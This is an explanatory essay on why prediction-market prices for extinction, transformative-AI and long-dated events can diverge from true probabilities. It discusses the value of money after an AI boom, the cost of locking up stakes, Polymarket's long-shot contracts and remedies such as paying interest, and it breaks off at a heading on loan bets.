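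The Second World War offers some evidence that investors learn from disasters they can survive. In *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Białkowski and Ronn studied markets in four countries facing possible collapse. Citing this work, Burdekin and Siklos report that the main Polish and French share indices fell by less than 25% from their earlier peaks, although both countries nearly disappeared as sovereign nations. According to Finer, Białkowski and Ronn concluded that investors underreacted in Poland and France at first, but that European investors eventually seemed to learn.

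A market in near misses would still not price the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Suppose traders correctly expect one serious nuclear crisis every ten years. The yearly risk of extinction is about 1% if one crisis in ten leads to a war that kills everyone, and about 0.01% if one in a thousand does. Contracts on the next crisis could have nearly the same price in both cases, and each crisis that ended peacefully would be only weak evidence about which rate was right.

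Traders who underestimate the risk of a catastrophe can also lose money before it happens if other people become frightened. If Buiter was right about a bubble in 2022, shareholders could have lost heavily without a war, because investors started to take the risk seriously. The possibility of such losses gives traders some reason to consider the risk. A contract on extinction itself doesn't give them this reason, because even traders who come to think extinction is more likely still have no reason to pay more than zero for YES.

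## Would money be worth more or less after transformative AI?

People who live through the arrival of transformative AI will still have some use for money, so a contract on its arrival wouldn't be worthless, as a contract on extinction would be. The price could still be too low if traders expect to gain from AI, or too high if they expect to lose their jobs to it.

Suppose throughout that traders give the event a 20% chance, so the contract would trade at 20 cents if k were 1.

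### If everyone gets richer

The economist Basil Halperin uses growth of roughly 30% a year as a benchmark for transformative AI in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Ten years of such growth would make an economy almost 14 times as large, compared with 1.2 times at 2% a year. Someone whose spending kept pace with the economy would spend about 11 times as much with the boom as without it. Under log utility, k is about 1/11, and a contract that pays out after the ten years would trade at 2.2 cents. With γ at 2, it would trade at 0.2 cents.

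The price depends heavily on the payout date. One year into the boom, the same person would be only about 27% richer than without it. With γ at 2, k would be 0.62 and the price 13 cents. A contract that pays out at the first clear sign of a boom pays its winners before they receive most of their new wealth. Even so, Halperin points out that people who expect to be rich next year have little reason to save this year. If they start spending more as soon as the boom looks certain, extra money already matters less to them.

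Extra dollars lose value fastest when they can buy only more of what people already have plenty of, but some things would stay scarce. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after full automation, suggest that the very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Suppose incomes rise tenfold and people keep spending the same share of their income on such land. The land's price also rises tenfold, so a dollar buys a tenth as much of it. Each piece matters to people as much as before, so k is 1/10. Without scarce goods, a tenfold rise in consumption would reduce k to 1/10,000 if γ is 4.

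Status works the same way as the beach, because outspending the neighbours costs ten times as much once they are ten times richer. Scarce goods stop money from becoming useless, but a fixed number of dollars buys less of them than before.

### If wages disappear

In February 2026, a widely read essay by Citrini imagined companies replacing white-collar workers with AI until there was too little spending to support the economy. Halperin wasn't convinced, because the income from what companies produce has to go to someone. But that income doesn't have to go to workers, so a growing economy could still leave most people poorer.

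Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total output by 50% but halves the typical household's share of consumption, because more goes to the owners of private AI companies. The household ends up with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its former consumption. Chen sets γ at 4, which gives a k of 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2. With a 20% chance of the advance, the contract trades at about 44 cents.

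The price depends heavily on how people divide the gains from the same advance:

| Household's share of total consumption | Change in its consumption | k | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | +50% | 0.2 | 4.7 cents |
| Falls by a third | None | 1 | 20 cents |
| Halves | −25% | 3.2 | 44 cents |

The contract's price also depends on γ. If the household's share halves, the contract trades at 31 cents when γ is 2 and at 25 cents when γ is 1 (log utility).

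Chen uses the model to price shares, not event contracts. In the model, the dividends of AI companies more than triple after the advance, while those of other companies rise by a fifth. Households pay extra for AI shares because these do best when households are short of money. If the advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times. If one in five such advances led to extinction, the figures would be 20.5 and 12.0, because dividends would then be worthless. High actual prices for AI shares don't confirm the model, since investors who simply expected large profits would pay them too.

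AI agents generated most of Chen's paper from a short outline and 25 automated tests. In a preface, Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, lists the paper's flaws, including poor coverage of earlier research, minor mathematical errors and an incorrect proposition about when households would try to block AI. The k of 3.2 doesn't depend on that proposition, because it follows directly from the change in consumption. But the halved share and the γ of 4 are assumptions, so the 44 cents is only an illustration of how large the effect could be.

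### If governments share the gains

Chen also considers a much larger advance, in which output rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth of what it was. Its consumption halves, so k is 16 and the contract trades at 80 cents. (The paper gives 160,000 for the household's marginal utility, a mistake that comes from leaving out the rise in output.)

Suppose the government then taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30% and gives the money to the household. Even if 27% of the money is wasted, the household consumes 3.5 times as much as before the advance. Its k falls to less than 0.01, and the contract trades at under 0.2 cents. AI is equally likely to arrive in both cases, so the price could fall from 80 cents to almost nothing only because traders had become more confident about tax policy.

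Halperin describes the economist's ideal as taxing the people who gain and sharing the money until an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. That would remove the differences in k between rich and poor. But Halperin has no clear picture of how to do this in practice, and is surprised by the lack of work on the question.

Trammell and Patel think that redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work. The harder problem is that owners can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. For example, an investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to one raising its tax on capital by putting all the earnings into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade to have twice as much in the other country. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year.

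### Who would sell the insurance?

The price would be 44 cents only if nobody sold the household cheaper protection. In one of Chen's examples, the household starts with 70% of all consumption and the AI owners with 30%. If output rises by 50% and the household's share halves, the owners' consumption more than triples. With γ at 4, their k is about 0.009, so they would be willing to sell YES for a fraction of a cent.

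If both groups could trade as much as they liked, the price would be about 5 cents, the same as if the household's share hadn't changed. As with the airline pilot and the owner of the oil well, the price would depend on the two groups' combined resources, which have grown.

In Chen's model they can't trade like this, because households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that haven't yet gone public, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. An event contract could help by letting a founder promise to pay workers if AI takes their jobs. But to restore the household's share, the owners would have to promise around half of the economy's current yearly consumption. An exchange that holds the full stake until the outcome would require the owners to deposit almost all of that before they have the money.

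### Saving before AI arrives

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how people would behave now if they expected their share of the gains from AI to depend on how much they already owned. In the model, all households start equally rich. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human work. In the main version, each household then receives AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns on that date. A household that is 10% richer receives 10% more AI labour and earns the wages from it permanently. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would produce this division.

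The model takes its possible arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other from the forecasting platform Metaculus. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Loan length and division of AI labour | Cotra's forecasts | Metaculus forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, equal shares | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 year, in proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 16.34% |
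| 30 years, equal shares | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 30 years, in proportion to wealth | 12.22% | 12.47% |

One-year rates rise so much because a household that lends its money has less capital of its own if AI arrives that year, and so receives less AI labour. The one-year rate is higher under the Metaculus forecasts because they assign a higher probability to an early arrival. Capital also earns ordinary profits, but these fall as everyone accumulates more of it. Since all households save equally, none ends up with more capital than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

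The exact rates aren't believable as forecasts. Households in the model save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme". The model also fixes the total amount of labour. If savings could pay for more AI workers, households would add to the wealth as well as compete for it.

The model still shows why the timing of a payout could determine whether the money is worth more or less than usual. A contract that pays out after AI arrives pays too late to help its holder get AI labour. A contract on an earlier milestone, such as an AI system that can do most of a researcher's job, might pay out while people are still competing to buy capital. Households in the model cut their spending sharply during that period, so an extra dollar is worth more to them than usual. The same person could therefore have a k above 1 for the milestone and far below 1 for the boom.

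Money that arrives after the competition is over can still earn high returns. Maresca's formula gives an interest rate of about 31% during the boom, although the figure in the paper's text is nearer 35%. At 31%, a dollar grows to about $15 in ten years. If someone's spending has grown 14-fold by then, those $15 matter to them about as much as the original dollar did. If their income has stayed flat, each of the $15 matters as much as a dollar did at the start. High returns therefore raise k mainly for people who don't otherwise share in the boom and can wait to spend the money.

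### Will owning capital matter more?

Trammell and Patel argue that owning capital will matter more after transformative AI than it has in the past. Until now, they say, machines have needed people to run them, so when the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable. This helped keep capital owners' share of income between about 20% and 40% in developed countries.

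The evidence for this account of the past is fairly strong. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that most studies find firms can't easily replace workers with capital. But if robots and computers could do all the work, adding machines would no longer require adding workers. Trammell and Patel expect capital owners' share of income to rise towards 100% in that case. If the rich also save more and earn higher returns, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest when the change happened, or to their heirs.

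Many people own very little capital of the kind that would do well in an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Many less wealthy people have most of their savings in a house, which Trammell and Patel consider one of the worst assets to own in such an economy. A cheap house doesn't help produce robots or energy, and the rich won't want to live in it. Its location would also matter less if people no longer needed to live near work. Land might do better, and the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

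Workers in poor countries could be in an even weaker position. Trammell and Patel draw on a 2021 paper in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. These countries have grown quickly by combining imported machines with plentiful workers, but having plentiful workers wouldn't help if the machines no longer required them. Trammell discusses the same problem in Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, and also expects inheritance to become far more important.

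This is mainly an argument for owning shares before the boom, and it doesn't mean that everyone should want dollars afterward. If share prices rise tenfold, a dollar in winnings buys only a tenth as many shares as it would have before. Trammell and Patel add that share prices could fall even while dividends rise, in which case the winnings would buy more shares.

Extreme inequality alone doesn't make k high either. Trammell and Patel allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms even if the economy no longer needed human workers. Suppose a boom doubles a worker's income and makes the owners a thousand times richer. Under log utility the worker's k is 1/2, so they would still pay less than 20 cents for the contract. A worker who cares mainly about keeping up with the owners might pay more.

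Some critics doubt that the owners would keep their wealth. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI can do everything but property laws stay the same. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. New work would lower k for people who would otherwise lose their wages. A breakdown of property law would have a less predictable effect, because it could make people desperate for money but also stop them from collecting their winnings.

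One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AI systems will end up owning the capital, because new kinds of assets will appear quickly and AI investors will understand them better than people do. Even today's shareholders might then become poor, which would give them the same reason as workers to want insurance. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that human ownership will be secure, and it makes a large difference to k.

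### What OpenAI told its investors

heise online's *Investments are donations* reports that OpenAI's website advised people to think of an investment in the company as a donation, because nobody knows what role money will play once *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists. AGI means AI with roughly human-level abilities across most kinds of mental work. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* presents the advice as a warning that money may become obsolete, but OpenAI wrote only that the role of money "may be difficult to know".

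NDTV also reports that SoftBank led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the warning didn't deter investors. They may not have believed it, or they may have taken it seriously and invested anyway. In that case, they would be reasoning like Berezin, who recommended shares despite the risk of nuclear war.

Uncertainty about the role of money after AGI doesn't necessarily lower the price of a contract on it. A trader's k is an average over everything that might follow the event. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 90% chance of making them rich, with a k of 0.1, and a 10% chance of leaving them in the position of Chen's worst-off household, with a k of 16. Their average k is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 16, or about 1.7. They would pay up to 30 cents for the contract, even though they probably won't need the money if they win.

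### What happens to the dollar itself

The value of a dollar after a boom also depends on central banks. Most aim for steady inflation. Halperin instead favours keeping the economy's total dollar income on a steady path, which would let prices fall when productivity rises.

Suppose a boom raises output by 50%. If inflation doesn't change as a result, a dollar buys as much as it would have without the boom. If total income in dollars doesn't change instead, prices fall by a third and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much. Someone whose consumption rises by half would then have a k of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 under log utility, and the price would match the probability. But Chen's displaced household would have a k of 4.7 instead of 3.2, and would pay up to 54 cents instead of 44.

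Prices could also rise. Halperin expects a boom to raise the interest rate that keeps the economy stable, and a central bank that didn't raise its own rate enough could cause inflation. If the boom made prices twice as high as they would otherwise have been, the household's k would fall from 3.2 to 1.6 and its maximum price to 28 cents. A 50% chance that the exchange wouldn't pay would have the same effect.

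The government could confiscate the winnings, which would lower k in the same way. But if it took a shareholder's other assets and left event contracts alone, the shareholder would need the winnings more, and k would rise.

Halperin also cites the economist Fischer Black's idea of an economy without prices in dollars or any other currency. Shoppers would pay for groceries directly with assets, such as a small piece of a stock fund. Some people would still be rich and others poor, so wealth would matter even without money. A contract promising one dollar would be worth something only if people had agreed how to convert dollars into whatever replaced them.

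### Giving the money away

For someone who plans to donate their winnings, k is instead the good an extra dollar would do if the event happens, divided by the good it would do otherwise. Their own standard of living hardly matters.

Suppose a donor wants to fund research on preventing AI disasters. Once transformative AI has arrived safely, most of that research may be pointless, so a payout then is worth little to them. If an extra dollar would do a tenth as much good then as in a slower world, k is 0.1 and they would pay at most 2.4 cents. They might value a contract much more if it pays out on an early sign that AI is advancing quickly. If an extra dollar for research would do five times as much good at that point as in a slower world, k is 5 and they would pay up to 56 cents.

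For a donor who wants to help poor people, the answer depends on who benefits from the boom. If governments share the gains widely, fewer people will need help and k will be below 1. If poor countries stop catching up, many people could remain as poor as they are now while AI makes medicine and food much cheaper. Each donated dollar could then do more good, and k would be above 1.

Patient donors could also invest now and give the money away later. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would hardly slow their growth if capital earned many times that. A foundation that expects poverty to persist after the boom could hold shares throughout it and have far more to give afterwards. Unlike a YES contract, the shares might keep some of their value if the boom never came.

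### Which way traders would push the price

The quarter of Americans who have no wealth can't buy much insurance against losing their jobs, while people who can afford to bet on AI are more likely to own shares and gain from a boom. This makes an ordinary dollar contract on an AI boom more likely to trade below the real probability than above it. Well-paid professionals who fear for their jobs could reverse that, because they have savings to bet with and wages to lose.

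| Trader | What they expect if the event happens | k | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of an AI company | To become extremely rich | Close to 0 | Down |
| Saver with a broad share fund and a secure income | To become richer | Below 1 | Down |
| Person who mainly wants land or status | To become richer, but to face higher prices for both | Below 1, but not close to 0 | Down |
| Professional who lives on a salary and owns few shares | To lose the salary | Above 1 | Up |
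| Professional in the same position who trusts the government to share the gains | To lose the salary but live better | Below 1 | Down |
| Homeowner who depends on wages | To lose the wages and some of the value of the house | Above 1 | Up |
| Anyone who expects the dollar to collapse or the exchange to fail | To win money they can't use | Close to 0 | Down |
| Donor to AI safety research, if the contract pays out after AI arrives | To receive the money too late | Close to 0 | Down |
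| Donor to AI safety research, if the contract pays out on an early milestone | To receive the money when the research is most urgent | Above 1 | Up |
| Donor to poor people who won't share in the boom | To do more good with each dollar | Above 1 | Up |

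## How does tying up money for years distort a price?

Anyone who bets on transformative AI may have to wait years for the result, and can't invest the stake elsewhere in the meantime. To isolate how much this lockup distorts the price, suppose that k is 1, and that traders agree on the probability and care only about their average winnings.

### The prices at which nobody wants to trade

Let R be what a dollar invested elsewhere will have grown to by the time the contract pays. A trader who buys YES at 10 cents gives up 10 × R cents on that date, in return for an average payout of p dollars. NO costs a dollar minus the YES price, and pays 1 − p dollars on average. The trader therefore buys

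- YES if its price is below p ÷ R
- NO if the price of YES is above 1 − (1 − p) ÷ R

Between these two limits, both contracts earn less than the outside investment, and a well-informed trader buys neither. If money elsewhere earns 5% a year, the limits are:

| Real-world probability | No trade over one year | No trade over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 5.7 cents | 0.6 to 39 cents |
| 10% | 9.5 to 14 cents | 6 to 45 cents |
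| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 31 to 69 cents |
| 90% | 86 to 90.5 cents | 55 to 94 cents |
| 99% | 94 to 99 cents | 61 to 99.4 cents |

The band is about 5 cents wide over one year and 39 cents wide over ten, whatever the probability. But nearly all of it lies above the real probability for an unlikely event and below it for a likely one.

Suppose a ten-year contract on an event with a 1% chance trades at 30 cents. NO costs 70 cents and will almost certainly pay a dollar, a gain of about 43%. The same money invested at 5% a year would grow by 63%, so traders who know the real probability have no reason to buy NO and correct the price. If YES fell to 0.3 cents instead, its buyers would more than triple their money on average and would soon push the price back up. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, traces the bias to this difference in how much money each side must put at risk.

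Where the price settles within the band depends on people who trade for other reasons, such as fun, insurance or a mistaken belief. If a few enthusiasts buy YES on a very unlikely event, they can push the price most of the way to the upper limit before anyone has a reason to bet against them.

By the same limits, a long-dated price says little about the probability of the outcome. A price of 30 cents is consistent with any probability between 26.5% and 31.5% on a one-year contract, but with anything from zero to 49% on a ten-year contract.

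### Betting on the return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket's contracts on the return of Jesus Christ show the effect clearly, because most traders put the probability at or very near zero. The 2025 contract opened in the spring, traded as high as 5 cents in its first few days, and then levelled off at about 3 cents. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people bet about $3.3 million on it over the year, mostly on NO.

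Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) explains that the 5.5% applies to traders who bought NO in April. A NO contract bought for 96 cents with nine months left returns 4.2%, or about 5.6% a year. US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, paid about 4% a year. At that rate, someone certain that Jesus would not return should have paid at most 97.1 cents for NO with nine months left. YES could therefore stay at 2.9 cents even if every informed trader put the chance of his return at zero. The extra cent or so in April probably compensated NO buyers for the risk that Polymarket would fail or settle the contract wrongly.

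Polymarket then listed "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?" *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) reports that its trading volume had passed $70 million by December and that YES traded between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year. PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* (2026) says that insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond" because NO pays about as much as a Treasury bill.

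If the lockup alone had set the price, YES would have started the year at about 3.8 cents and drifted down to zero. It actually started at around 2.5 cents, so people who bought NO then accepted a lower return than a Treasury bill would have paid. On 10 February it reached 4.7 cents, of which the lockup could explain only about 3.4 cents.

Polymarket itself had created the incentive behind that jump by opening a second market on whether the first contract would be above 5 cents on 17 February. Traders who bet yes in the second market could profit by pushing up the price of Jesus's return in the first. Edelstein (2026), in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows*, reports that the attempt failed and the second market paid those traders nothing, after more than $665,000 of trading. While the odds were up, Polymarket advertised them on social media. Edelstein quotes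 the economist Rajiv Sethi, who wrote that the price movements had "nothing to do with the aggregation of information".

The lockup explains why so few people bet against a price of 3 cents, but not why anyone buys YES. Someone who believes the outcome will happen would have little use for the winnings, so k is probably also close to zero. Some buyers may enjoy telling people about the bet. Others may be collecting the rewards that Polymarket pays to traders who keep offers open on both sides of a market.

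Parry describes a more calculating motive, in which traders who don't think Jesus will return buy YES to resell it at a higher price. Holders of NO may later want their cash for a better bet, such as one on an election, and they have to sell to get it. If NO drops from 97 to 95 cents, YES rises from 3 to 5, and someone who bought YES at 3 cents can sell at a gain of two thirds.

This had already worked during the 2024 US presidential election. In late October, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, traded at around 0.3 cents. On election day it rose to about 1.5 cents because holders of NO urgently wanted cash to bet on closer races, even though her chances hadn't improved. Anyone who had bought YES in October could sell for five times what they paid. In June, the Democrats had traded at 6.5 cents in Kentucky, though their real chance was perhaps 1%. Betting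 against them would have earned about 16% a year at little risk, but traders preferred to keep their cash available.

For many of these traders, the outside return was therefore whatever they could make on Polymarket's other bets, not the interest on a Treasury bill. Cash from elsewhere couldn't come in quickly, because moving money onto the platform took days and required cryptocurrency, and Americans weren't allowed to trade there.

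The chance to resell may also attract buyers to contracts on other unlikely events. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that purchases of long shots on Polymarket had gained 6.6% on average after one day but had lost 36% by settlement. Some of the early gain may come from purchases at outdated prices, which few traders could make.

### Are long-dated contracts less accurate?

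The no-trade band assumes that everyone agrees on the probability. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) showed how waiting can push prices towards 50% when traders disagree. Suppose YES costs 80 cents and traders want a 10% return for the wait. Only people who put the chance above 88% buy YES, and only people who put it below 78% buy NO. Most of those who drop out put the chance between 80% and 88% and would otherwise have bought YES, so the price falls towards 50%.

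At 80 cents, a given sum buys four times as many NO contracts as YES contracts, so the market can lose more buyers of YES than of NO without the price falling. If beliefs were spread evenly around 80%, the two losses would cancel exactly. The price falls if beliefs just above 80% are more common than beliefs just below it. They usually are in this model, which builds on Manski's, because the price is already closer to 50% than the typical trader's belief. Page and Clemen also simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some of them with log utility, and the bias appeared every time. It was strongest for very likely and very unlikely events.

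They then examined more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets that had lasted over a month. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before a market ended, but were more biased towards 50% the further away the end was. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for contracts priced at 20 or 80 cents with more than 100 days to run.

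The lockup probably didn't cause all of that bias. For the wait alone to make a 20-cent contract 4.7 points too high, money invested elsewhere would have to earn almost 6% before settlement. At 5% a year, that takes about 14 months, and a bias of 10.9 points would take over two and a half years. Either traders wanted a much higher return than 5%, or they also had other reasons for overpaying for long shots.

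The largest recent study covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how far prices have to move away from 50% to match what happened, using this formula:

log of the real odds = a + b × log of the odds in the price

If a is zero, prices are accurate when b is 1 and too close to 50% when b is higher. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away. When b is 1.32, events priced at 10 cents happen only about 5% of the time.

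The results by subject suggest that waiting is only part of the explanation:

| Subject | b in the last hour | b from two days to a week before | b more than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

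Tying up money for a month costs the same whether the contract is on a film award or an election, yet long-dated entertainment prices were about right and political ones were far too close to 50%. Le calculates that a political contract at 70 cents a week before the result should be read as a probability of roughly 83%. A week's interest on a dollar is about a tenth of a cent, so the lockup can't account for a gap of 13 points. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that the bias may depend on the balance between traders' private information and noise, which shifts as news arrives, so the bias could also change over time.

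Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where the effect of waiting should be easiest to see. Gebele and Matthes focused on the high end, using Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week. They assumed that, among contracts equally far from settlement, the most expensive were practically certain to pay. If so, any discount left on those contracts must be compensation for waiting. It averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how many of the most expensive contracts they counted as certain.

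Correcting other near-certain prices for this discount removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for long-dated contracts to look too cheap. The correction worked about as well on events that Gebele and Matthes had not used to estimate it. Their method may overstate the effect of the lockup for two reasons. Some of the contracts they treated as certain may have involved real doubt, which would count as part of the discount. They also excluded contracts whose prices later fell sharply, which removed many of the cases where doubt was justified.

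The correction helped less with overall accuracy, which Gebele and Matthes measured by squaring the differences between prices and the rate at which events happened. More than 180 days before settlement, the correction reduced this error by 20%.

Traders are clearly willing to pay to avoid waiting. After an event on Polymarket ends, winners can't collect until the platform confirms the result, which takes at least two hours, and longer if someone disputes it. Some winners instead sell their shares at 99.9 cents, giving up a tenth of a cent per share only to be paid sooner.

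### Paying traders to wait

The obvious remedy is for the exchange to pay interest. Kalshi has paid it on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%, according to Maresca. Polymarket pays only on selected long-running contracts, and Kalshi's rate can change.

Suppose traders can earn 5% elsewhere and an exchange pays 3.25% on what they staked, whether they win or lose. For an event with a 1% chance, that interest lowers the upper limit of the no-trade band from 5.7 cents to 2.7 if the contract settles in one year. If it settles in ten years, the interest lowers the limit from 39 cents to 21, which is still far above the 1% probability because the small gap between the two rates compounds for a decade.

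In practice the exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each and the price then halves. The trader staked $500 but now earns interest on $250.

Nobody can yet measure the effect on real contracts that run for many years, because the payments began too recently. Maresca instead tested the idea in 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI agents. Each agent had $10,000 and some private evidence about an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. The event was either four days or two years away. Agents could also invest in a safe asset that earned 4% a year or a risky one that earned 10% on average.

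| | Average error in the final price | Share of wealth in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years, 4% interest | 2.1 points | 62% |

Interest removed about 83% of the extra error and brought back most of the money. But the extra error was only 0.7 points to begin with. Maresca, who had extended Antweiler's model to these markets, expected about 6 points, so that an event with a 5% probability would trade at 11 cents.

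The small error in the simulation doesn't show that real markets would be as accurate. With a safe return of 8% over two years, the no-trade band for a 5% event runs from about 4.6 to 12 cents. The lockup allows a price of 12 cents, but somebody has to bid it up that far. The agents were told to maximise their wealth, so none was likely to buy a long shot as a joke. The simulation is better evidence that waiting drives traders away than that prices stay accurate after they leave. Maresca adds that a market with less money in it is easier to manipulate, as the Jesus contract was in February.

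### Investing the stakes

Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' money in a mixed portfolio of assets. The dollar behind each pair of contracts would grow until settlement, and the winner would receive all of it. If it grew as fast as the traders' own investments would have, the no-trade band would disappear and the price would equal the probability.

Traders have different alternatives, so one investment may not suit them all. Someone who keeps savings in Treasury bills would be satisfied with an exchange that bought Treasury bills, but someone who expects 10% a year from shares would still see a large cost in a ten-year contract. Antweiler proposes letting the investments reflect each trader's attitude to risk. For NO on a very unlikely event, though, a Treasury bill is the fairer comparison, because both are nearly certain to pay, while shares earn more partly because they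 are riskier.

Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as they should if the interest Kalshi pays makes waiting cheaper. The platforms also differ in their customers, fees and rules, so this is weak evidence that interest is the cause.

Paying interest on only some contracts could make prices on the others less accurate. A trader on Polymarket can buy both YES and NO in a contract that qualifies for the 4% and earn the interest without betting on the outcome. With that alternative available, traders may demand a larger discount to buy NO on contracts that don't qualify. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see this effect clearly in the data.

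### Releasing the money early

An exchange can also reduce the amount of money it holds. Suppose a Polymarket question asks which of eight candidates will win. A trader who holds one NO contract on each of seven candidates is sure to receive at least six dollars, because only one of the seven can win. On many such questions, Polymarket lets the trader exchange the seven contracts for six dollars now and a YES contract on the eighth candidate.

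If the other seven have almost no chance and a near-certain contract normally trades at 96 cents, that package is worth $6.96, or 99.4 cents for each NO contract. The discount for waiting shrinks from 4 cents to 0.6 cents. Prices on these questions stayed closer to a dollar, and Gebele and Matthes found the smallest discounts on questions with the most possible answers. The method could work for a question about which year an AI milestone will arrive, but not for a single yes-or-no question.

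Futures exchanges use *margin*: traders deposit only part of what they could lose and add more if the price moves against them. Suppose a trader could bet against the 1% event for ten years with a deposit of 10 cents per contract. The trader would give up at most ten years' growth on 10 cents, or 6.3 cents, and so would buy NO whenever YES was above 7.3 cents, rather than only when it was above 39.

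Margin works best when prices move gradually and the exchange has time to ask for more money. A contract on a sudden event can jump from 7 cents to a dollar overnight. The seller would then owe 93 cents with only 10 on deposit, and the exchange would have to cover the rest if the seller couldn't pay. A catastrophe could leave many traders unable to pay at the same time, so margin could turn a price that is too high into one that is too low.

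Traders could instead borrow against their contracts. A NO contract on the return of Jesus is almost as safe as a bond, and a bank that trusted Polymarket might lend 90 cents against it. If the loan cost 6% a year, a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere would lose about 6% a year, rather than 10%, on most of the stake. A trader who could earn only 5% would gain nothing from the loan. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has experimented with such loans. Lenders of real money would charge for the risk that the platform failed or settled the contract wrongly.

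### When the event changes the outside return

All these remedies are harder to apply if the event affects what money earns elsewhere. Suppose an AI-driven boom within ten years has a 20% chance, and a dollar in a share fund would grow to $10 with the boom and $2 without it. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = $3.60. Traders who would otherwise own the fund, and who care only about averages, won't buy either side of an ordinary contract on the boom if its price is between 5.6 and 78 cents.

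If the exchange put the stakes in Treasury bills at 4%, the band would still run from 8 to 67 cents. If it put them in the share fund, the band would disappear, but the price would be too high. With a 20% chance of a boom, YES would pay $10 in a boom, or $2 on average, and NO would pay $2 otherwise, or $1.60 on average. YES would therefore trade at 2 ÷ 3.6, or 56 cents. Because the stakes would be in shares instead of dollars, the odds would be multiplied by the ratio of the fund's value in a boom to its value otherwise, just as they were with dollars and francs. This calculation does not yet allow for k.

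A boom could also move the prices of contracts that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a contract on an earthquake with a 1% chance of happening has five years left. At an outside return of 5%, the upper limit of the no-trade band is 22 cents. If a boom raised that return to 15%, the limit would rise to 51 cents. Holders of NO would want to sell to invest elsewhere, and the price of YES could more than double with no change in the risk of an earthquake. An exchange could prevent much of this by paying the prevailing interest rate. A fixed 4% would offer less protection as outside returns rose.

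## Can a loan replace a bet on the end of the world?

A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless because its winners would be dead. A *loan bet* avoids this by having the sceptic give money today to someone who expects disaster. The believer repays a larger sum later if the world is still there. If it isn't, the believer has had the use of the money and never has to repay it.

The economist Garett Jones called this "uninsurance" on Econlib (2012). An insurer collects premiums and pays out after a disaster, while a seller of uninsurance collects money and pays out only if there is no disaster.

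### Three loans

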